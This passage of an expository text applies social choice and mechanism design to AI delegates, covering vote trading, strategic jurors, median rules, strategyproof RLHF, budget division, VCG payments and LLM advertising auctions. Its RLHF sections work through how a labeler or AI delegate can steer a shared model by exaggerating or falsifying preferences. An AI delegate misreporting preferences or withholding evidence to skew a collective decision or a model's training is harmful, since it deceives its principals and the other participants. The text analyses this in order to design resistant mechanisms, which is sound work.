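| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A trade gives each of its two parties 2 points, whatever trades the others make. But if all three trades go ahead, everyone loses overall. A member that refuses to trade does even worse, because it loses 6 points when the other two trade.

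Koehler (2014) proves in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that vote trading requires the same kind of preferences as a majority cycle. The members' preferences here form such a cycle. Passing only the first pair's two bills gives the three members 2, 2 and −6, so members 1 and 2 prefer it to passing none. Passing the first two pairs' four bills gives them 4, −4 and −4, which members 1 and 3 prefer to passing only the first two bills. But members 2 and 3 would rather pass none than those four. Some majority may therefore want to replace whatever set of bills a trade produces.

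A designer could discourage such trades by keeping ballots secret, because a delegate that cannot check how its partner voted has little reason to rely on the deal. This reason for secrecy is separate from Lavi's view that voters need anonymity mainly as protection against powerful regimes, a need that might disappear once power is widely distributed. Secrecy also makes supervision harder, because principals need to see their delegates' ballots, and anything that proves to a principal how its delegate voted could also prove it to a trading partner. The designer would need a way for principals to check ballots without being able to pass the proof on to others.

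Banning trades would also block the beneficial ones, such as the deal that passes all three bills in the first example. Delegates can express how much they care about a bill in other ways. For example, they can bargain under a lottery, as in the moral parliament, or spend credits on votes, which a later section covers.

### Talking before the vote

So far we have assumed that each delegate knows which option it prefers. Often its preference depends on facts that other delegates know, and then a delegate can gain by voting strategically even when there are only two options. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) study this in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, using a jury of three. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which is correct with probability *p*, between 50% and 100%. A cautious juror wants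 to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a stern juror wants to convict if at least one does.

Suppose two cautious jurors and one stern juror vote without talking, and conviction requires unanimity. If the cautious jurors vote according to their evidence, the stern juror's vote matters only when both of them vote to convict. Both have then seen evidence of guilt, which is enough for the stern juror, so it should vote to convict even if its own evidence points to innocence. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof only when voters know which option they prefer, and here the stern juror has to infer this from the cases where its vote would count.

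The jurors could solve this by honestly reporting their evidence before they vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen model the discussion as a non-binding straw poll and ask whether a juror can gain by lying in it when the others are honest. Each juror is cautious with probability *q*, independently of the others, and does not know which of the others are cautious.

Under unanimity, a stern juror with evidence of innocence should lie. Its report changes the verdict only if both other jurors have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case, the stern juror wants a conviction, and only a false report will get it. In every other case the lie is harmless, because the stern juror can block the conviction with its own vote if the straw poll shows that the others' evidence also points to innocence.

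Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. If the other two are cautious and have evidence of guilt, the lie still brings about the conviction that the stern juror wants. But if the other two are stern and have evidence of innocence, the lie persuades them to convict a defendant whom all three would acquit if they knew the truth, and the liar can no longer stop them. Honesty is the best policy for a stern juror if the second situation is at least as likely as the first, which is true when

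((1 − *q*)/*q*)² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

A cautious juror with evidence of guilt faces the mirror image of this problem, with *q* and 1 − *q* swapped. Together, the two conditions show when everyone can be honest in equilibrium under majority rule:

| How often the evidence is right | Chance that a juror is cautious |
|---|---|
| 60% | 48% to 52% |
| 80% | 36% to 64% |
| 95% | 19% to 81% |

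Better evidence makes honesty easier to sustain, because jurors are then more likely to have seen the same thing as the others.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a unanimity rule has an equilibrium in which everyone reveals their information only if the members are certain to agree once they have shared it. Whenever unanimity allows such an equilibrium, every other voting threshold does too. This complicates the earlier suggestion, based on Ali's bargaining games, that requiring unanimity may protect minorities. A delegate with a veto can block a plan that would hurt its group, but it can also mislead the others without risk.

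The model also implies that if jurors know one another's types and the types differ, full honesty isn't an equilibrium under any voting rule, as Peter Coughlan showed in 2000. When jurors don't know one another's types, they tell the truth under majority rule because each might be in the majority, and lying would then mislead their own side. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that making people declare their biases before a debate is incompatible with getting them to share everything they know.

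Publishing each AI delegate's instructions would help principals and outsiders check what it is trying to achieve. But publishing them would also show the other delegates which side it is on, which would give it more reason to slant what it reports. For example, a delegate known to oppose new spending might withhold a study showing that a spending bill would work.

The model assumes that nobody can verify what the speakers report. If speakers can prove what they know, the comparison between voting rules can reverse, and unanimity can encourage more disclosure than any other rule. AI delegates often could provide proof, for example by sharing the document they read or a calculation that others can rerun. A committee could require delegates to attach evidence to their factual claims. That would deal with false reports, but a delegate could still withhold a document that nobody else knew it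 had.

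## Learning one policy from many reports: medians in place of averages

Voting on bills one at a time is strategyproof when the delegates' preferences are separable. But many decisions are about amounts, such as a speed limit or the hours of computing time a project gets. In the earlier averaging example, five delegates wanted 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and the delegate that wanted 60 could raise the outcome from 42 to 50 by reporting 100. If the outcome is the median, or middle report, it stays at 30 despite this exaggeration. Researchers have applied the same idea to training an AI system on the judgements of people who disagree, and to dividing a budget.

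### Single-peaked preferences and phantoms

In the earlier speed-limit example, each delegate has a best number and likes other numbers less the further they lie from it on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the best number is the peak. A delegate can rank numbers on opposite sides of its peak in either order, so one with its peak at 30 may prefer 50 to 20, or 20 to 50.

The median of the five reports is 30. The delegate that wants 60 gains nothing by reporting 100, because both numbers are above 30 and the median stays the same. It can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which takes the outcome further from 60. Likewise, the delegates that want 10 and 20 can move the median only by reporting more than 30, which takes the outcome further from what they want. The delegate that wants 30 already has its best outcome.

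Groups of delegates cannot gain by misreporting together either. To push the median above 30, at least one of the delegates with peaks at 10, 20 and 30 would have to report a higher number, and that delegate would be worse off. The median is therefore group-strategyproof, unlike voting by committees.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median peak is also the Condorcet winner. The delegates with peaks at 10, 20 and 30 prefer 30 to any higher number, and those with peaks at 30, 60 and 90 prefer 30 to any lower number.

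In 1980 Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. In the version that Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) use in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, the rule must treat all voters alike, and small changes in the reports may cause only small changes in the outcome. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 fixed numbers. These fixed numbers are called phantoms, because they work like the ballots of voters who do not exist. With five delegates there are six phantoms:

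| Phantoms | Outcome for reports 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 |
|---|---|
| Three at 0, three at 100 | 30, the ordinary median |
| Five at 0, one at 100 | 10, the lowest report |
| One at 0, five at 100 | 90, the highest report |
| All six at 50 | 50, whatever the delegates report |
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40 |

Nobody can gain by misreporting under any of these rules, but whoever places the phantoms has a great deal of influence over the outcome.

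The evenly spaced phantoms in the last row are the most useful for a designer who wanted to take an average. Their outcome, 40, is the same as in Renault and Trannoy's equilibrium, where all five delegates exaggerated under averaging. The designer now gets that result from sincere reports, which principals can still use to check their delegates. Even spacing also protects minorities. If three delegates want 100 and two want 0, the ordinary median is 100, but evenly spaced phantoms give 60.

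### Several dimensions

Suppose three delegates decide how many hours to spend training a model and how many to spend testing it, and the outcome is the median report for each. This rule stays strategyproof as long as each delegate's preferences about one number don't depend on the other and every combination of the two is possible.

To see why the first condition matters, suppose a delegate would like 50 hours each for training and testing but cares most that the total is 100. The other two delegates both report 70 hours for training, so the median is 70 whatever the first delegate reports. For testing, they report 20 and 80. If the first delegate sincerely reports 50 for testing, the total is 120, but if it reports 30, the total is the 100 it wanted. Kim Border and James Jordan proved in 1983 that only dictatorial rules are strategyproof for one standard family of preferences in which the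 amounts interact like this.

The second condition fails whenever the numbers have to add up to a fixed budget. It can also fail when the group is choosing how an AI system should behave, because a system that does more of one thing may have to do less of another.

### How one labeler can steer a policy

Developers often train a language model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When these people disagree, each is in effect voting on how a single system will behave.

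*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* models this vote. Each of *k* labelers compares *n* fixed pairs of outputs. A labeler's reward for an output is a weighted sum of the output's features, such as brevity or politeness, and each labeler has its own weights. The labeler usually picks the output with the higher reward, but less reliably when the two rewards are close. An algorithm uses these answers to learn a policy, which is a rule for what the system does in each situation. The designer wants the highest average reward across labelers, while each labeler cares only about its own reward. A labeler misreports by answering as someone with different weights would.

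An algorithm that estimates everyone's rewards and adds them up invites exaggeration, as score voting did. Here is the paper's worst case with numbers filled in. Eleven labelers choose between outputs A and B, and weights may go up to 10:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Output B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| True weights of ten labelers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
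| True weights of the eleventh | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False weights of the eleventh | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone answers sincerely, A wins with a total reward of 9.9 against 0.1 for B. If the eleventh labeler answers as if it cared only about feature 3, which no labeler cares about, B's total becomes 9.95 and B wins. The eleventh labeler's true reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the other ten get nothing.

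This attack works because the other ten use only a tenth of the permitted range. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would block it but would not make the method strategyproof. In another of the paper's examples, labeler 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeler 2 only about feature 2. Output A has 0.5 of each feature, and B has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. A wins by 1 to 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as it likes feature 1, its rescaled weights are 0.71 and −0.71. B then wins by 0.53 to 0.5, and labeler 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

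### What any strategyproof method must lose

The paper's main negative result is that every strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of labelers. Suboptimality is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the chosen one, on a scale where the best policy earns about 1 in the worst case. The bound is 0.5 with two labelers, 0.8 with five and 0.99 with a hundred, and collecting more comparisons does not lower it.

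The proof turns the training problem into an election. It considers a single situation with several possible outputs and gives each output its own feature, so that labelers can rank the outputs in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof algorithm must then either always choose one particular labeler's favorite output or choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose it always chooses the favorite of labeler 1, who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four labelers value B at 1 and A at 0. It picks A, which has an average reward of 0.2, although B's average is almost 1. An algorithm limited to two outputs can do even worse, because both may be worthless to everyone.

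This sketch covers only deterministic policies, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about deterministic rules. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the appendix has a separate argument for randomised policies, based on Gibbard's work on lotteries. In its example, each labeler has a different favourite output, but they all share a second choice that they value almost as much. A lottery over dictatorships never picks the shared second choice, and rules restricted to two outputs rarely pick it if there are many outputs, so the average reward is close to 1/*k*.

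The appendix describes strategyproof lotteries as mixtures of dictatorships and two-option rules, which is too narrow. A component of Gibbard's mixtures may depend on a single ballot without always picking its first choice. For example, drawing a ballot and tossing a coin between its top two options is strategyproof, and it would pick the shared second choice half the time. Giving each labeler many favourites above the shared option would probably repair the argument, because such a lottery would then seldom pick that option.

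The appendix also has a harder problem. It attaches only one set of utilities to each ranking, but Gibbard's theorem for ranked ballots requires sincere reporting to be best for every set of utilities that fits the ranking. The argument may therefore miss policies that respond to how strongly labelers prefer one output to another. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that describing every strategyproof mechanism for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem. The bound looks solid for deterministic policies but less certain for randomised ones.

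### The pessimistic median

To avoid the lower bound, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* restricts the problem and replaces the sum of the labelers' weights with a median. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each labeler, estimate the weights that best explain its answers.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the answers leave plausible. More answers make this set smaller.
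3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each labeler and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic one, and it guards against policies that look good only because of an estimation error.

The restriction is that the policy must be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy for a given set of weights then sets each feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative, regardless of the weight's size. If the algorithm knew the labelers' weights exactly and the number of labelers were odd, it would amount to a majority vote on each feature and be exactly strategyproof.

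The election in the lower-bound proof violates this restriction, because choosing one output means giving up the features of all the others. Real features often conflict too. Suppose the system has to give either a short answer or a detailed one:

| Labeler | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The medians favour the detailed answer, but labeler 1 prefers the short one. If labeler 1 reports a weight of 0 on detail, the median for detail drops to 1 and the short answer wins. The size of the weights now matters, so a labeler can gain by understating one of them.

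Even where the restriction holds, a labeler can gain a little by misreporting, because the algorithm only has estimates of labelers' preferences. With high probability, the gain is at most a constant times *κ*√(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler, and *κ* is larger when the labeler's comparisons give little information about some of the policies the algorithm might choose. Quadrupling *n* halves this limit. The remaining incentive is to exaggerate a real preference. For example, a labeler who slightly prefers brevity may worry that the algorithm's estimate will show a dislike of it. The paper proves the same bound on the policy's quality whether labelers exaggerate in this way or answer sincerely.

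That bound has two parts, one that shrinks as √(*d*/*k*) and one that grows as *k*√(*d*/*n*). If the number of labelers doubles, each must therefore provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The proof of the first part relies on an unstated assumption that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their average. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3. The average is −0.6, so the group as a whole would do better with less of the feature. But the median is 1 however many labelers take part, so the algorithm pushes the feature as high as it can, following the majority's mild preference over the minority's strong one.

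### Delegates as labelers

The theorems still apply when AI delegates give the answers, because the theorems concern only the answers and how much each participant values the policy. Delegates can compare many more pairs than people can, which reduces what they could gain by misreporting. A designer could also ask them to state their weights directly. That would remove the estimation error and make sincere reporting a dominant strategy, as long as the policy can set each feature independently. Delegates could still trade support on different features, as legislators trade votes on bills.

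Delegates also make it harder to measure how strongly a participant feels. The model infers strength from consistency, so a person who picks the shorter answer nine times out of ten seems to care more about brevity than someone who picks it six times out of ten. A delegate that always gives the same answer to the same question would appear to have a very strong preference, even if its principal is almost indifferent. If the method adds up weights, that delegate would gain influence without ever choosing an answer its principal likes less. The median is much less sensitive to this because it limits the effect of extreme weights.

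### When ordinary training is strategyproof

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, even ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof if every labeler is perfectly consistent. They study the common version, which pools all the answers without recording who gave them. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that each question the system later faces has two possible answers, and that the training questions are representative of the later ones. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a labeler at random for each question and following that labeler's choice.

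Suppose three labelers answer a question for which the model can match their combined answers exactly. Labeler 1 slightly prefers A and would naturally choose it 60% of the time, while the other two would each choose it 20% of the time. The trained model picks A a third of the time, the average of the three rates. If labeler 1 always chooses A, the model picks it 47% of the time. Labeler 1 therefore gains by exaggerating, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler can always gain by exaggerating a little more.

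In the limit of this process, a labeler always picks the answer it prefers. Its answers then show only which answer it prefers, not how strongly, so it cannot exaggerate. Choosing the less preferred answer can only make the model worse for the labeler, so answering sincerely is a dominant strategy. If each labeler has the same weight on every question, the procedure is equivalent to random dictatorship. A designer could also settle each question by majority vote, which is strategyproof for the same reason as voting by committees.

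This is compatible with the finding that RLHF is manipulable, because inconsistent answers reveal how strongly a labeler feels, which the labeler can overstate, while perfectly consistent answers reveal only a direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the gap between the two cases shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive, although their upper bound on the gap stays large if a labeler is nearly indifferent on even one question. AI delegates could come closer to the strategyproof case than people do, since developers can make a model's answers nearly deterministic.

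The result also doesn't avoid the welfare loss that strategyproofness can cause. Suppose one of ten labelers gains 10 if the system answers A instead of B, and the other nine lose 1 each. A is better by 1 in total, but random dictatorship picks it only 10% of the time. A coin toss would be better for the group on average because it would pick A half the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, when welfare is measured relative to a model that answers at random.

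The estimated losses were smaller in data on how people would allocate kidneys, distribute donated food, judge chatbot answers and resolve trolley problems. They were lower where larger majorities agreed. These estimates come from people who had no stake in manipulating the results, and they rely on consistency as a measure of how much people care.

The guarantee also depends on limiting each question to two answers. A language model can give many different answers to an open question. If delegates may rank three or more of them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem again applies to deterministic rules, even on that single question.

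### Dividing a budget

Dividing computing time among projects breaks the condition that every combination must be possible. Suppose three delegates propose how to divide 100 hours:

| | Training | Evaluation | Maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Delegate 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Delegate 3 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Average | 43.3 | 26.7 | 30 | 100 |
| Median of each column | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

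The medians leave 20 hours unused. The average uses them all but, as before, rewards exaggeration.

Freeman and colleagues solve this with moving phantoms. They assume that a delegate judges a division only by its distance from the delegate's ideal, summed over all projects. Delegate 1, for example, would be 40 away from a division of 50, 30 and 20. With *n* delegates, each project gets the same *n* + 1 phantoms, which all start at 0 and gradually rise. Each project's share is the median of its reports and the phantoms, and the process stops when the shares add up to the budget.

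In a version called independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. In the example they stop at 0, 25, 50 and 75:

| Project | Reports and phantoms in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0, 10, 25, **50**, 50, 70, 75 | 50 |
| Evaluation | 0, 20, 20, **25**, 40, 50, 75 | 25 |
| Maintenance | 0, 10, 10, **25**, 50, 70, 75 | 25 |

If delegate 3 exaggerates by asking for all 100 hours to go to maintenance, the division doesn't change. Freeman and colleagues prove that every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof for these preferences, which isn't obvious, since reports affect where the phantoms stop. They also show that the independent markets rule gives the same division as the equilibrium of a game in which each delegate may spend up to one credit on each project and the budget is split in proportion to the spending. As with averaging, a suitable set of phantoms gives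 the result that delegates would otherwise reach by acting strategically.

The independent markets rule is proportional. If each delegate wants to give the whole budget to a single project, each project's share equals the fraction of delegates that support it. But the rule can choose a division that every delegate likes less than some other division. Suppose two delegates both want 60 hours for training, but the first wants the remaining 40 for evaluation and the second wants them for maintenance. The phantoms stop at 0, 25 and 50, so training gets 50 hours and evaluation and maintenance get 25 each. Both delegates would have preferred 60, 20 and 20.

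A different moving-phantom rule avoids this waste by raising the phantoms one at a time. It minimises the delegates' total distance from the outcome, but it can leave a large minority with nothing. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, a hundred voters want the whole budget to go to one project, ninety-nine want it all to go to another, and the first project gets everything. Freeman and colleagues also prove that no moving-phantom rule is both proportional and free of waste.

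De Berg, Freeman and colleagues found in *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) that there are strategyproof rules other than moving phantoms. But those that treat all voters and all projects alike and respond smoothly to the reports face the same known limits on how close they can come to a fair division. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on moving-phantom rules for budgets that come in whole units, such as graphics processors.

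### Whether the preferences fit

All these guarantees depend on the shape of the delegates' preferences, which can't be determined from the reports. Suppose the delegate that reported 90 in the opening example needs 90 hours for a training run that is useless if it stops early. If it can't get 90, it wants the number to be as low as possible, because the hours would be wasted. Reporting 90 makes the median 30, but reporting 0 makes it 20, which the delegate prefers. Its preferences are not single-peaked, but its sincere report would also be 90 if they were.

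A designer could check for single-peaked preferences by asking delegates to rank several amounts instead of naming only their favourite. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five amounts are single-peaked, so this would reveal many violations. But the rankings are also reports, so a delegate that benefits from the median rule could give a false single-peaked ranking to keep the rule in place. The check is more reliable if the designer wrote the delegates' objectives and can inspect them directly.

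Total distance can misrepresent budget preferences in a subtler way, because it treats an hour on any project as equally important. In the example with three delegates, delegate 2 wants 50, 40 and 10 hours and gets 50, 25 and 25. If it asks for all 100 hours to go to evaluation, each project gets a third of the budget. That is worse for delegate 2 if every hour counts equally. But if it cares more than three times as much about evaluation hours as about the others, it benefits from the false report, because evaluation rises from 25 hours to 33.

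A perfect fit is unlikely, so it may be more useful to measure how much the misfit matters. The designer could ask delegates to rate many possible divisions, then run a program that searches past or simulated votes for cases where a false report would have got a delegate a division it rates higher. If the gains are rare and small, the rule may be good enough. This test also relies on the delegates' honesty, but they have less reason to lie if their ratings cannot affect any decision.

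Developers can also train a delegate to care only about total distance from its principal's ideal budget. The delegate then has no reason to misreport, whatever its principal cares about. But if the principal cares mostly about evaluation, this sincere delegate gets her a worse result than a strategic one would, so she has a reason to replace it.

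## Making delegates pay for their influence

The median removes the reward for exaggeration, but it barely reflects how much each delegate cares. A designer who wants strong preferences to count for more can add up the delegates' reported values, as score voting does, and then charge each delegate for the value that the others lose because of its report. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this charge, the VCG payment, between 1961 and 1973.

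### What each delegate pays

Take the three delegates from the score-voting example, multiply their scores by ten, and read each score as the number of credits an option is worth to the delegate:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Delegate 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Delegate 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 13 |

B wins. Each delegate then pays the amount by which its participation reduces the others' total value. Without delegate 1, C would have won and given the other two 13 instead of 11, so delegate 1 pays 2. Without delegate 2, A would have won and given the others 16 instead of 13, so delegate 2 pays 3. Delegate 3 pays nothing, because B would still have won without it.

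Under score voting, delegate 1 could make A win by reporting 0 for B. It can still do this with payments, but the others would then get 8 instead of 13, so it would pay 5. Its net value would be 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 8 − 2 = 6 if it reported truthfully.

In the general case, a delegate's payoff after paying is its own value for the winner, plus the others' reported values for the winner, minus a number that depends only on the others' reports. If the delegate reports truthfully, the rule picks the option that maximises the sum of the first two terms. A false report can't make that sum larger, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the payment gives each participant the same goal as the group. If no option has a negative value for anyone, a truthful delegate never pays more than the winner is worth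 to it.

The other delegates' reports in effect set a price for each option. For delegate 1, A costs 5, B costs 2 and C is free. If delegate 1 reports truthfully, it gets the option with the greatest value to it minus the price.

### When a delegate cannot afford its bill

This proof assumes that delegates have quasilinear preferences, meaning that each option is worth a fixed number of credits to a delegate, however many credits the delegate holds. Suppose delegate 1 has only 1 credit. A truthful report would elect B and cost the delegate 2 credits, more than it has. It would have to report 0 for every option and accept C, its least favourite, because C is the only option it can afford.

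The assumption can also fail, less obviously, when the amount a principal would pay depends on how many credits she has. She might pay 8 credits for B when she has 100 but only 3 when she has 10, so what B is worth to her depends on her other bills. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends some of the theory to such cases by using willingness to pay in place of value, but only for a restricted class of preferences.

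*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that VCG payments fail for language models because a model's preferences depend on its prompt. It argues that a delegate with one prompt does better by reporting the preferences it would have under another. The proof above rules this out for any fixed set of values, so the claim can hold only if the delegate judges the result by different values from those it had when it reported. If the delegate represents a principal, the result should be judged by the principal's values. A bad prompt may cause the delegate to misreport those values, but payments cannot correct that kind of representation error.

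### What payments make possible

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that any deterministic rule that uses payments to make truthful reporting dominant must be an affine maximiser, if at least three options can win and delegates may place any value on any option. Such a rule gives each delegate a fixed weight and each option a fixed bonus, and picks the option with the highest weighted total plus bonus. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) describes this result as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money. The rule can still be a dictatorship, with all the weight on one delegate, but any other set of weights is also allowed.

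Many attractive rules are not affine maximisers. Suppose a designer wants to protect the worst-off delegate by picking the option whose lowest value to anyone is highest. Delegate 2 values X at 5 and Y at 4:

| Delegate 1's values | Lowest value for X | Lowest value for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 0, Y 10 | 0 | 4 | Y |
| X 20, Y 50 | 5 | 4 | X |

Delegate 1's price for each option can depend only on delegate 2's report, because otherwise delegate 1 would submit whichever report got it the same option for less. Delegate 1 is truthful in the first row only if Y costs at most 10 more than X, and in the second row only if Y costs at least 30 more, so no prices make it truthful in both.

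### Where the money goes

In the opening example, the delegates pay 5 credits in total. If they shared this money equally, delegate 3 could report 5 instead of 3 for C. B would still win, but delegate 1's bill would rise from 2 to 4 and delegate 3 would collect a third of the increase.

More elaborate refunds do not solve the problem. Suppose two delegates are deciding on a project. Each can value it at any amount from −1 to 3, and it should go ahead when the total is positive. Holmstrom (1979) proved that for a continuous range of values like this, every efficient scheme in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy has the form Groves described. Each delegate pays a fee that depends only on the other's report, minus the other's reported value for the project if it goes ahead.

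Let *f*(3) and *f*(−1) be delegate 1's fee when delegate 2 reports 3 or −1, and let *g*(3) and *g*(−1) be delegate 2's fee when delegate 1 does. For the payments to cancel out in every case, the fees would have to satisfy four equations:

| Delegate 1's value | Delegate 2's value | Required fees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | *f*(3) + *g*(3) = 6 |
| −1 | −1 | *f*(−1) + *g*(−1) = 0 |
| 3 | −1 | *f*(−1) + *g*(3) = 2 |
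| −1 | 3 | *f*(3) + *g*(−1) = 2 |

The first two equations imply that the four fees add up to 6, but the last two imply that they add up to 4. So the budget cannot always balance. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz, and Mark Walker proved versions of this result in the 1970s.

Someone outside the group therefore has to take the surplus or cover the deficit. Nisan points out that VCG payments generally don't cover the cost of a public project. For example, if a project costs 10 and three delegates value it at 5, 4 and 3, they pay 3, 2 and 1, which leaves a deficit of 4. Designers can avoid this with the scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet if they accept truthful reporting as only an equilibrium.

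### Auctioning a text one word at a time

Most payment schemes for language models are about advertising, where the participants already expect to pay. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for a text that several advertisers want to influence. Each advertiser supplies a single number as its bid and a language model that writes the kind of text the advertiser wants. The platform generates the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simpler version of the auction, it averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids.

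Suppose delegate 1's model would write "Alpha" with a probability of 80% and "Beta" with 20%, and delegate 2's model would do the reverse. If they bid 3 and 1, "Alpha" has a probability of (3 × 80% + 1 × 20%)/4 = 65%. To settle the token and delegate 1's charge, the platform draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "Beta" if the number is below the probability of "Beta":

| Number drawn | Token | Delegate 1 pays | Reason |
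|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Beta | 0 | Its bid was too low to change the token |
| 0.5 | Alpha | 1 | A bid of 1 would have been just enough |
| 0.9 | Alpha | 0 | A bid of 0 would have been enough |

This works like Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the lowest bid that would still have won. Dütting and colleagues prove that such a charge exists whenever a higher bid always moves the probabilities closer to those the bidder wants. Averaging the probabilities meets this condition, but averaging their logarithms does not. Dütting and colleagues do not assume that advertisers can put a value on every text, so they don't prove that truthful bidding is dominant in general. Their formula implies that it is dominant for a delegate whose loss is proportional to the distance between the probabilities it wants and those it gets.

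The auction also assumes that the platform knows each advertiser's true model. Because the auction averages the models, an advertiser can pull the result toward its preference by exaggerating, though Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could gain by misreporting its model. If delegate 1 submits a model that always writes "Alpha", the probability of "Alpha" rises to 80%, exactly what it wanted. If its true value per unit of probability is 3, the improvement is worth 0.45 to it, while its average payment rises by only 0.13.

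Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) make the same criticism in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, and add that an advertiser might pay for each word leading up to the airline's name in a sentence recommending the cheapest flights to Hawaii, then lose the bid for the name itself.

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction with a version of Google's Bard and two invented brands, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. When the auction averaged probabilities, the text advertised both brands if the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. When two hotels competed with nearly equal bids, the text sometimes mixed up their names and advertised a nonexistent "Gamma Resort". This showed that bids can steer a text smoothly, but it did not test whether anyone would bid truthfully.

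### Choosing among finished replies

Soumalias and colleagues let advertisers judge whole replies instead. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, the platform generates candidate replies to a user's question. Each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it, either directly or through its own language model. The platform then picks a reply at random, giving higher probability to replies that advertisers value and that its ordinary model would be likely to write.

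They do not use the standard VCG payment because it requires finding the best of all possible replies, which is computationally infeasible. If the search is imperfect, truthful reporting may no longer be a dominant strategy. In the opening example, suppose a faulty search picks A when everyone is truthful but B when delegate 1 reports 0 for A. Delegate 1 then gets 6 by lying and 5 by telling the truth.

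MOSAIC avoids this by choosing probabilities that are exactly optimal for the replies on the list, even if the list misses better ones. Suppose a single advertiser values one reply at 1.1 and another at 0, and the platform's ordinary model considers them equally likely. With MOSAIC's standard setting, the advertiser's average results are:

| Report for the first reply | Chance of that reply | Average value | Average payment | What is left |
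|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (true) | 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The advertiser pays even though it has no rivals, because it moves the reply away from what the ordinary model would have written.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for any given list of candidates. But as on Habermolt, this doesn't prevent strategic influence over which options are on the list. The platform writes better candidates when advertisers supply short descriptions of themselves. Soumalias and colleagues want these descriptions to be factual and easy to verify, but an advertiser could still choose the true description that produces the most favourable candidates.

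The guarantee also doesn't mean that everyone benefits from taking part. An advertiser that values all the candidates at zero or more can expect not to lose, but one that dislikes some of them may lose. Staying out may not help either, because the others can still produce a reply that harms it.

The experiments used Llama 2, 50 questions with two advertisers each, and 25 random seeds per question. Four candidates generated with the advertisers' descriptions gave better results than 20 generated without them, and 20 generated with them came close to an estimate of the best achievable result. The process took about as much computing as five ordinary queries, including the evaluation of the replies. The advertisers reported truthfully in every run, so the claim that truthful reporting is in their interest rests on the theorem rather than the experiments.

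### Charging for a say in fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with training a shared model rather than producing single replies. For example, several hospitals that cannot afford a model each might share one. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much the group likes them. The provider then trains the shared model to maximise the members' total reward without moving too far from the original model.

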